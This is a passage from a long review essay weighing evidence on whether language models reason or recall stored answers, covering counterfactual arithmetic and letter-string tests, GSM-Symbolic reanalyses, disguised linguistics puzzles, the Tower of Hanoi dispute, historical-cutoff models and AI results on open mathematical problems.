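In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task and tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time. For example, the models had to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10, work with a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Someone who understands how carrying works just has to carry at nine instead of ten.

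The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the usual ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This is good evidence that the models' performance depended on how often a rule appeared in their training data, because difficulty alone is unlikely to produce that order.

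Two other explanations need ruling out. A model may overlook the new rule and answer under the old one, so Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, such as asking for the number after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed them. The altered task may also be harder than the original. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but hypothesize that people would cope given enough time.

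One of Wu and colleagues' arguments for memorisation seems doubtful. GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four, which they attribute to memorised sums. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and most have probably never been added in any text. A well-practised procedure that works only in base 10 would explain the result better.

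### The dispute over altered alphabets

The longest argument over a perturbation test concerns Hofstadter's letter puzzles. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a new set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', so on a puzzle that half the students solved, it would succeed about 64 per cent of the time. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle as the students did. It beat another 40 students on digit matrices, a task the researchers had invented, in which the solver fills the last cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training in it.

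Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might have been repeating its training data. When they shuffled the alphabet, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s, because the last letter is again replaced by the next one in the shuffled alphabet.

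Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with symbols, and recruited 263 people to compare with the models. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people scored 75.4 per cent on the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 48.8 and GPT-4 45.2. People did about as well with an altered alphabet as with the ordinary one, but the models' scores dropped, most of all with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, people scored only 26 per cent and GPT-4 19.5, whatever the alphabet. Those puzzles are a weak test, because scores that low can't fall much further when the alphabet changes.

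The digit matrices gave a more mixed result, in percentages:

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Blank cell in a random position | 77.1 | 47.7 |

GPT-4's score barely changed without the digits, so it can't have been relying on stored facts about them. Its score fell by 33 points when the blank was moved, although it could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. In the original version the blank comes last, so the answer is also the next piece of text, which is what a language model is trained to predict. GPT-4 may have had the right rules in a form it could use only to continue a sequence.

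Lewis and Mitchell also tested 18 pairs of analogous stories. GPT-4 chose the right story all 18 times when it came first and 13 times when it came second, while people scored 78 per cent in either order. By McNemar's test, if order made no difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about one time in 16, so this is weaker evidence of an order effect than it looks.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered alphabets test counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and that language models were known to count badly. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions, without anyone suggesting this, and did about as well as people. It did equally well with a freshly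 shuffled alphabet, so it was not repeating published answers.

Even with code, GPT-4 missed 50 of 120 puzzles, including all 20 in which it had to repair a faulty sequence and 14 of the 20 in which it had to sort one. In 23 of its 50 errors, it had followed another rule that fitted the example. For instance, sorting x k l y w by the shuffled alphabet gives x y l k w, but so does swapping the second and fourth letters. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share of such errors among people's errors, 39 per cent compared with GPT-4's 46.

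The comparison also changed two things at once, because the version with code let GPT-4 reason at length before answering, while the version without code allowed it to give only its answer. The improvement may have come from the reasoning, the code or both. A version with lengthy reasoning but no code would have helped separate their effects.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver can see what follows t in a list without knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 had named the next letter correctly every time in their comprehension checks, which is strong evidence against the counting explanation for the simplest puzzles. The evidence is weaker for puzzles that move two places along, where GPT-4 got 9 of 10 sequence extensions wrong after failing to use code to measure the gap.

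The exchange established that these models handled unfamiliar alphabets badly when they had to answer immediately, and that GPT-4 could do much better under other conditions. It did not establish what caused the original failures. The models are also old, and the 2025 survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* reports that Claude 3 matched people on a related letter-string task.

### New numbers in school arithmetic

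GSM8K is a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tried did worse on the new versions, which made their test, GSM-Symbolic, the best-known evidence that language models do not really reason.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The 50 versions of one problem are not independent evidence, since a model that can't handle fractions may fail them all. The paper therefore used a statistical model that gives each source problem its own difficulty, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole problems, each with all its versions.

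They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with 8 boxes of 25 apples scores 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3, and one with 80 boxes of 250 scores 4.3. After accounting for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared when Długosz and colleagues used any of four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt.

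A non-significant result does not prove that a model lost no accuracy. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test could easily miss a fall of a few points. Długosz and colleagues also left out the original work's most striking experiment, in which adding a single clause reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. Their reanalysis refutes the conclusion about language models in general, but not the finding that some were fragile.

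Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 source problems. Changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models, and distracting material caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. We would expect this if better models had learned the arithmetic. But GSM8K and its variants have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on more versions of these problems.

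### Puzzles in disguised languages

Linguistics Olympiads give school students puzzles about languages they don't know. Each puzzle includes some phrases with translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate more. A language model may already know the language, so *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the languages in 82 British puzzles by swapping their letters.

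The exchange has to preserve whatever the solver needs. The Turkish ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Swapping these vowels at random would make the pattern much harder to find. Specialists therefore wrote rules for each puzzle, and in this one a pair of vowels could change places only with another pair. Two former Olympiad medallists checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still worked.

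The best models scored about 59 per cent on the original puzzles, and the highest score on the disguised ones was GPT-5's 48 per cent. Khouja and colleagues also gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised version. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same six puzzles, models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored only 5.8 points lower. This comparison matters more than the 11-point fall in the top score because that fall has no human baseline. On the easier puzzles, at least, the reasoning models relied on familiar spelling no more than people did.

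The models seem to have lost knowledge of the languages more than memory of the answers. Scores fell by nearly 60 points on puzzles about Japanese, Finnish and Italian, which appear in a great deal of training text. Scores on five new puzzles that nobody had yet put online fell about as much as scores on the other puzzles. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8 per cent of the original questions, including a correct translation into Welsh, but only 2 per cent of the disguised ones.

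*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) develops that last check into a separate test. It deletes individual examples from such puzzles and records which questions depend on each one. A solver that reasons from the examples should fail those questions or say that it can't answer, so in this test an unchanged score is a sign of retrieval.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each model by its worst result across the versions of each puzzle, and GPT-5 fell to 29 per cent. They take this as a sign of brittle reasoning, but luck explains part of the drop. A solver with an 80 per cent chance of getting each version of a question right would get all six versions right only 26 per cent of the time.

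Models much stronger than GPT-5 have appeared since. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested some of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, on the problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Those problems were new but not disguised, so the results don't show whether the gap has closed.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the limits of an answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. The method can be described in one sentence: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and move the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

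*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on gradually larger versions of this and other puzzles and found that their performance suddenly collapsed. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models managed the opening moves but deteriorated sharply beyond about 8 disks. They also wrote less when the puzzle became too large. The original researchers saw this as a failure to generalise a simple pattern.

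Critics replied that the models had failed at writing out long lists. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models had to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Listing every move would take more than 160,000 tokens, even at five tokens a move. Errors also accumulate over a long list, so a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will solve 8 disks without an error 77 per cent of the time, but 10 disks only 36 per cent of the time.

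The researchers tested one version of this objection by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choice. The model still collapsed at 8 disks, and it did slightly better with randomness, solving 18.2 per cent at that size. Random choice was therefore not the main cause, though a model can make slips without it. Their better evidence is that R1 failed a river-crossing puzzle whose solution has only 11 moves, so length can't explain the failure. Each step of that puzzle may be harder, because a player has to search for a legal crossing, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi the next move follows from a simple rule.

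The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard example in programming textbooks and a model could have recalled the code. A better test would forbid direct moves between the two outer pegs, ask for a program that solves the altered puzzle, and run it on stacks of several sizes. This would avoid the limit on output, and code recalled for the standard puzzle would fail.

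### What a rule and a store of cases predict

A short general rule and a store of cases can produce the same score on familiar problems, but they should fail differently. A rule's accuracy depends on the number of steps and hardly at all on how common the items are, while a store's accuracy falls as problems get further from the nearest stored case and is lowest for rare cases. Wrong answers also help distinguish them. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63. A model that answers 62 has added in base 10, while one that answers 64 has probably tried to add in base 9 and made a mistake.

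A model that succeeds with new items may still be relying on stored examples. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied how language models form new words and found that analogy with known words plays a part. An English speaker can likewise turn an invented adjective into a noun by copying the ending of similar words, without applying any rule.

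Many of the results above fit a third possibility, a procedure with the usual conditions built in. Compression can explain why a learner would acquire one. As an invented example, suppose a program for addition takes 200 bits if it works only in base 10 and 220 bits if the base can vary. On text that contains only base 10, a learner that minimised codelength would acquire the narrower program because it is 20 bits shorter. But if the text also contained sums in other bases, the narrower program might need 7 extra bits to encode each answer that differs from the base-10 one. Three such sums would add 21 bits, which would make the general program the better choice.

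A perfect compressor should therefore adapt after a few examples at most. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition in each base, and the gap narrowed but remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16. A supporter of the compression thesis can fairly say that GPT-4 compressed this kind of data poorly. This defends ideal sufficiency, but not practical sufficiency at GPT-4's loss.

Successes need to be interpreted with the same care, because a reasoning model's success may come from reinforcement learning. Scores also depend on how a model answers. With the same weights, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44 per cent on the disguised puzzles when it reasoned at length and 30 per cent when it did not.

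| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | Bearing on the compression claim |
|---|---|---|
| Little loss from new surfaces or new rules | A general rule, or earlier practice with the variants | Supports practical sufficiency if the model had only pretraining and had not met the variants |
| Little loss from new surfaces, large loss from a new rule | A procedure with the usual rule built in | Fits compression of ordinary text, but counts against practical sufficiency at that loss |
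| Large loss from new surfaces, worst for rare items | A store of cases | Counts against practical sufficiency at that loss, and leaves ideal sufficiency untouched |
| No loss when needed evidence is missing | Recalled answers or background knowledge | The score is not evidence of reasoning, so it can't support the claim |
| People lose as much as the model | A harder problem or an unclear instruction | None until the experimenter fixes the test |

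## Setting problems whose answers could not have been stored

A perturbation test alters a familiar problem, so the altered version may also have been in the model's training text. Experimenters can reduce this risk by choosing a problem whose answer was not in that text. They can generate a new problem, train the model only on text older than the answer, or pick a question that nobody has answered yet.

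### Programs that print a sequence

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sets a task taken from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. A model is given a sequence of bytes, written as numbers from 0 to 255, and has to write the shortest program that prints it. Anyone can run the program to check that it prints the sequence. The model also has few stored answers to recall, because hardly any text pairs such a sequence with a short program for it.

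One of their illustrations is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits. It starts with arbitrary numbers, then counts up by threes from 110, by ones from 156 and by fives from 182, and ends by repeating seven of the earlier numbers. Gzip can't shorten it. A language model with arithmetic coding compresses it to 416 bits. The model soon predicts each run well, but every switch to a new run has a high surprisal, and the jump from 173 to 156 alone takes 11 bits. A program that generates the sequence takes only 320 bits: 181 for the arbitrary numbers, 21 to 24 for each run and for the repeat, and 47 to join the pieces.

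The test uses a megabyte of each kind of natural data (recorded speech in three formats, Wikipedia text and human DNA), cut into 128-byte pieces. Yoran and colleagues also wrote a small programming language with operations such as counting, reversing and interleaving, and ran random programs in it to produce synthetic sequences averaging 76 bytes. They trained their own models, SeqCoder, on up to a million of these programs and their outputs. The table compares the larger SeqCoder with GPT-4o, the strongest general model in the main comparison. The middle column gives the average length of GPT-4o's working programs relative to gzip's file for the same sequence.

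| Data | GPT-4o: programs that work | GPT-4o: length relative to gzip | SeqCoder: programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | about 0% |
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 0.1% |
| Speech, summary features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 0.1% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | about 0% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.2% | 1.94 | about 0% |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 92.5% |

GPT-4o's higher scores are less impressive than they look. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of working programs by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. More than 95 per cent of the programs for natural data just repeated the input, compared with about 20 per cent of those for synthetic sequences. Repeating the input gives the correct output without capturing any pattern in the data.

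These results seem to count against the idea that a model with low predictive loss can also find rules. Language models compress Wikipedia far better than gzip does if we leave out their weights, yet GPT-4o's programs for pieces of Wikipedia were almost twice as long as gzip's files. A supporter of the compression thesis can reasonably reply that a model predicts English using knowledge stored in its weights, and a short program can't use that knowledge without including it. There may be no usefully short program for 128 bytes of an encyclopedia. The synthetic sequences are a fairer test because such a program certainly exists for each one, and GPT-4o failed on more than half of them. Many of its errors were counting mistakes, such as repeating a number too many times. The models date from 2024, and models have become much better at programming since, so the scores are weak evidence about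 current systems.

The main weakness of generated problems is that even an unlimited supply of new ones rules out only stored answers, not a narrow skill. SeqCoder compressed new synthetic sequences to 38 per cent of their original size, well ahead of gzip, but it almost never produced a working program for natural data. The synthetic sequences all came from one small set of operations, and SeqCoder was trained on a million problems made from the same set. The code used to measure its programs was also built from those operations, which helped it in the same way as "successor" helps with the letter puzzles.

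The test is also circular as evidence for the thesis. If we score intelligence by how short a program the model writes, better compressors will be more intelligent by definition. The scores would be evidence for the thesis only if they predicted success at something else.

### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that success "would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

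The proposal bears directly on compression because of an argument in *LLMs can't jump* by Zahavy (2026), a researcher at the same company. Zahavy argues that finding a short description of data can't explain the discovery of general relativity, because so little data required a new theory. The only known failure of Newton's theory of gravity was a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Zahavy thinks that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact, and got there by imagining physical sensations, such as those of a person in a falling lift. On this view, a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions themselves.

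Rough codelengths support the first part of this. The unexplained drift was about 43 seconds of arc per century. Specifying one of a hundred possible values takes 7 bits, and identifying the planet takes a few more. The equations of general relativity surely take many more bits. A learner that minimised L(M) + L(D|M) on the astronomical records of 1911 would have kept Newton's theory and added a correction for Mercury.

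A compressionist can reply that physicists had existing theories to compress as well as astronomical records. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, allows nothing to travel faster than light. Any description of physics that included both had to specify where each one applied, so a single theory might be shorter. Zahavy mentions that Einstein found this kind of division in physics unacceptable. Nobody has compared the lengths of the two descriptions in bits, so neither side can yet use this case as evidence.

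Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, accept that compression is not enough but doubt that imagined sensations are the missing part. Their example is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off infinite energy, and in 1900 Planck avoided this result by a purely mathematical step, proposing that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Experimenters in Berlin had already measured the spectrum of hot bodies, and Planck found a formula that fitted their measurements before he could explain it, so Balani and Panda's further claim that he had no dataset to compress is hard to accept. Fitting the formula was compression, but explaining it took something more, or at least a search through assumptions that physicists had not considered.

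Balani and Panda also report the objection that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity largely by deduction. But Feynman started from quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could not have reached them the same way.

A test of the leap itself should set the cutoff no later than 1906, because Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea behind the falling lift, in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could have learned the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach. It would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein until 1915 and required a good deal of mathematics.

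### What models trained on old text can do

Several groups have trained language models only on historical text. The largest described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computation. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The twin did better on tests overall, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. Talkie can't have picked up these abilities from leaked copies of modern tests, so the result is useful but modest evidence for the compression thesis.

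Talkie's most interesting result is in programming. Its training text contained nothing about digital computers, but given a few examples of Python, it could sometimes write a new function that worked. In one case the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the test allows 100 attempts at each problem and counts any success, so a lucky edit would also pass. All of talkie's correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. Models trained on old text have improved slowly with size, but they still do far worse than models trained on the web.

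No model has come close to repeating Einstein's discoveries. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI Achieve an 'Einstein-Style' Scientific Breakthrough?"; 张, 2026) reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of its sources. Hla had also told it about Einstein's falling lift. Someone who knows the answer can hardly avoid giving such hints, because even choosing one observation out of a thousand to mention provides about 10 bits of guidance.

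For now, these failures are weak evidence about what prediction can achieve, because the models perform poorly at everything. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren. Talkie scored 35.6 per cent and the paper's own TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, scored 27.9, while guessing among four options gives about 25. TypewriterLM was trained on only 54 billion tokens of old text, much of it full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, training on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30 per cent as much as training on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

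Historical models also show what happens when a model has neither a stored answer nor a rule to apply. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875 that, in interpreting the word "computer", went from calculation to statistics, then to statistics of deaths, and finally to diseases of the lungs. Each association is reasonable for 1875, but together they don't amount to reasoning about the word.

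### How later knowledge leaks in

A single modern physics textbook in the training text could invalidate the 1911 test, because it would contain the whole answer. At 100,000 tokens, it would make up one part in 540,000 of TypewriterLM's training text. Modern text can slip in because old books often have modern introductions and footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of series that began before 1913, because the catalogue dated every volume by the year its series started.

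Modern AI is another source of leaks. Scanning software built on language models sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text it transcribes. The training that turns a model into a conversation partner can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies, and after this stage an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern web page. According to the description of one of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model from the same project includes some data from after 1900.

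Luo and colleagues measured leaks in two ways. First, they calculated each model's surprisal, in bits per byte, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The historical models had higher surprisal for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model did not. This shows that the cutoffs were effective on average, but an average could hide a few leaks. They therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events and counted how many each model could give some correct information about, even if it got the year wrong. The table gives results for the versions trained to answer questions.

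| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The low figures in the last column are weak evidence that little leaked. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events its training text was meant to cover, so it would probably also fail to describe most of the later events that had leaked into that text. The models with the best recall also had the most visible leaks, and a model good enough for the 1911 test would need far better recall than any of these.

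An easier method is to ask a modern model to reason as if it were at an earlier date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking such answers by splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, dating each one by when it became public, and estimating how much each claim from after the earlier date contributed to the prediction. The check covers only what the model writes down. A model trained on text that reveals the outcome can use it to choose the right facts from the period without ever mentioning a later one.

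### Questions that nobody had answered

The experimenter can't leak the answer to an open problem because they don't know it. Mathematics suits this method best because a computer can check a proof regardless of how the model found it.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is a good example. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at a point, we can undo the map near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere.

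In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came from work with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It is a map with a constant Jacobian determinant that sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question.

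The model is very unlikely to have recalled this map, because mathematicians had cared about the conjecture for 87 years and somebody would have noticed a published counterexample. Shortly after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians used to believe about the conjecture, and Claude replied that it was still open (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). This reply is only weak further evidence, since a model can fail to recall something it has stored.

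Blind search is just as unlikely. In three dimensions, a map made of polynomials of degree 5 or less has 168 coefficients, so even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^80 possible maps. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Something in the model's training, or in Alpöge's guidance, must have narrowed the search enormously.

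One spectacular result could still be a fluke, and companies choose which results to announce. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade, each solved for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1 to 5 per cent, and noted that AI systems had by then solved only 3 of the 50 problems in the public collection FrontierMath Open Problems.

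Lists of problems chosen without regard to which ones AI has solved are therefore better evidence. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that the First Proof project had 30 mathematicians grade AI answers to ten hard problems, and that seven of the problems received a passing grade. That total combines the results of four AI systems, so no single system may have solved seven. A broader count from early December 2026 ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The AI results were not mainly counterexamples, a pattern that might have suggested a talent for trying things until one works. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past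 decade.

Problems listed as open have sometimes already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website on which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved, but some had been solved years earlier and the list had not been updated. A model that solves a problem listed as open may therefore be reproducing an existing solution. This is a serious concern for obscure problems, but much less so for the hundred that mathematicians discuss most.

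Together, the mathematical results are very strong evidence that AI systems do more than retrieve stored answers. They are weaker evidence that lowering predictive loss is enough for intelligence, because developers also trained these systems with methods other than prediction.

### Known methods in new combinations

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the systems only recombine what mathematicians had already worked out. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, considers this a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions. But he adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's.

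But recombination is more than retrieval. Suppose a proof needs eight known techniques in the right order, out of a thousand that a good mathematician might know. There are 10^24 such sequences, so specifying one takes about 80 bits. The training text may contain all eight techniques, but it does not contain the sequence, which the solver has to work out by recognising what each step calls for. Most human mathematics also recombines known techniques in this way, and since we call that reasoning, it would be odd to call it retrieval when a machine does it.

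The sceptic's point is better read as being about which ability the results demonstrate. Applying known methods to a question somebody else has posed is abstract reasoning, but inventing a concept that makes a new question possible may be a different ability. Hassabis seems to have this in mind when he says, as reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, that solving a conjecture is not enough and that AI needs to come up with groundbreaking ones. Open problems can't test for that, because someone has already posed them.

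Sometimes nobody can yet say whether a proof contains a new idea. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A few days later, Humphries (2026) wrote in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that a computer had checked the proof but human experts did not yet understand it. The check establishes that the theorem is true, but not how much of the argument was already in the literature.

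### Tracing answers to the training text

A more direct way to tell retrieval from reasoning is to find out which training documents an answer depended on. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two language models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated how much each document in a sample of the pretraining text had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer.

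For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical questions, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. They tended to show how to carry out the procedure, in formulas or code, and the same ones mattered for many questions of the same type. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned general procedures for arithmetic but stored facts one by one. However, the influence scores are approximations, and the answer to a mathematical question could have been in a document outside the sample.

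Later work has studied the question by choosing which procedures go into the training text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) pretrained networks on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then trained them further on other tasks. Different kinds of procedural data improved different reasoning skills. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than tracing can provide, though only for small artificial tasks. Applying either method to the Jacobian counterexample would require access to Anthropic's models and training data, which outside researchers don't have.

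## Checking whether a text predictor models what the text is about

Tracing an answer to the training text can show that a model learned a general procedure, but not that it represents the things the text describes. Sutskever expects a model to form such a representation if it predicts text well enough. Some linguists think learning to predict text can't produce one, however low the loss falls, because text contains words but not the things they stand for.

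### An octopus that predicts messages

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known version of this objection in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language. A language model trains only on expressions, which they call form, and they argue that it cannot learn from form alone what speakers intend to communicate.

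In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and sends that person's replies itself. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!" without being detected, because similar messages have had that reply before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

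The story combines a claim about behaviour with a claim about reference. The claim about behaviour is that the octopus will eventually fail to pass for the missing islander. This now looks weak, since current models offer sensible advice about bears, although they have trained on far more than two people's small talk, and many have also trained on images. The claim also conflicts with Mahoney's argument about perfect prediction, because an octopus that knew the exact probability of every reply would send what the islander might have sent, even about the bear. Bender and Koller answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That is a good objection to a lookup table, but a compressor doesn't store its replies one by one.

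The claim about reference is that an octopus that had learned only from messages couldn't pick out the coconut if shown several objects. Predicting the messages better wouldn't change this. If connecting words with things is part of intelligence, the claim counts against the view that ideal compression is enough for intelligence.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning depends mainly on the role a concept plays, rather than on the objects it refers to. We understand what a postage stamp is, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Nobody has considered all these cases, so a list of objects can't determine the concept. A stamp's role is, roughly, that we pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone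 will deliver the letter. "Justice" has a role too, although there is no object to point at. Text contains many clues to such roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. They compare learning meaning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon.

They accept that reference is part of some words' meaning, and that a model trained only on text lacks that part. But the missing part may be small. They cite research in which text-only models reproduced much of the geometry of colour, and in which a few examples linking words to things were enough to align a model's concepts with the real ones.

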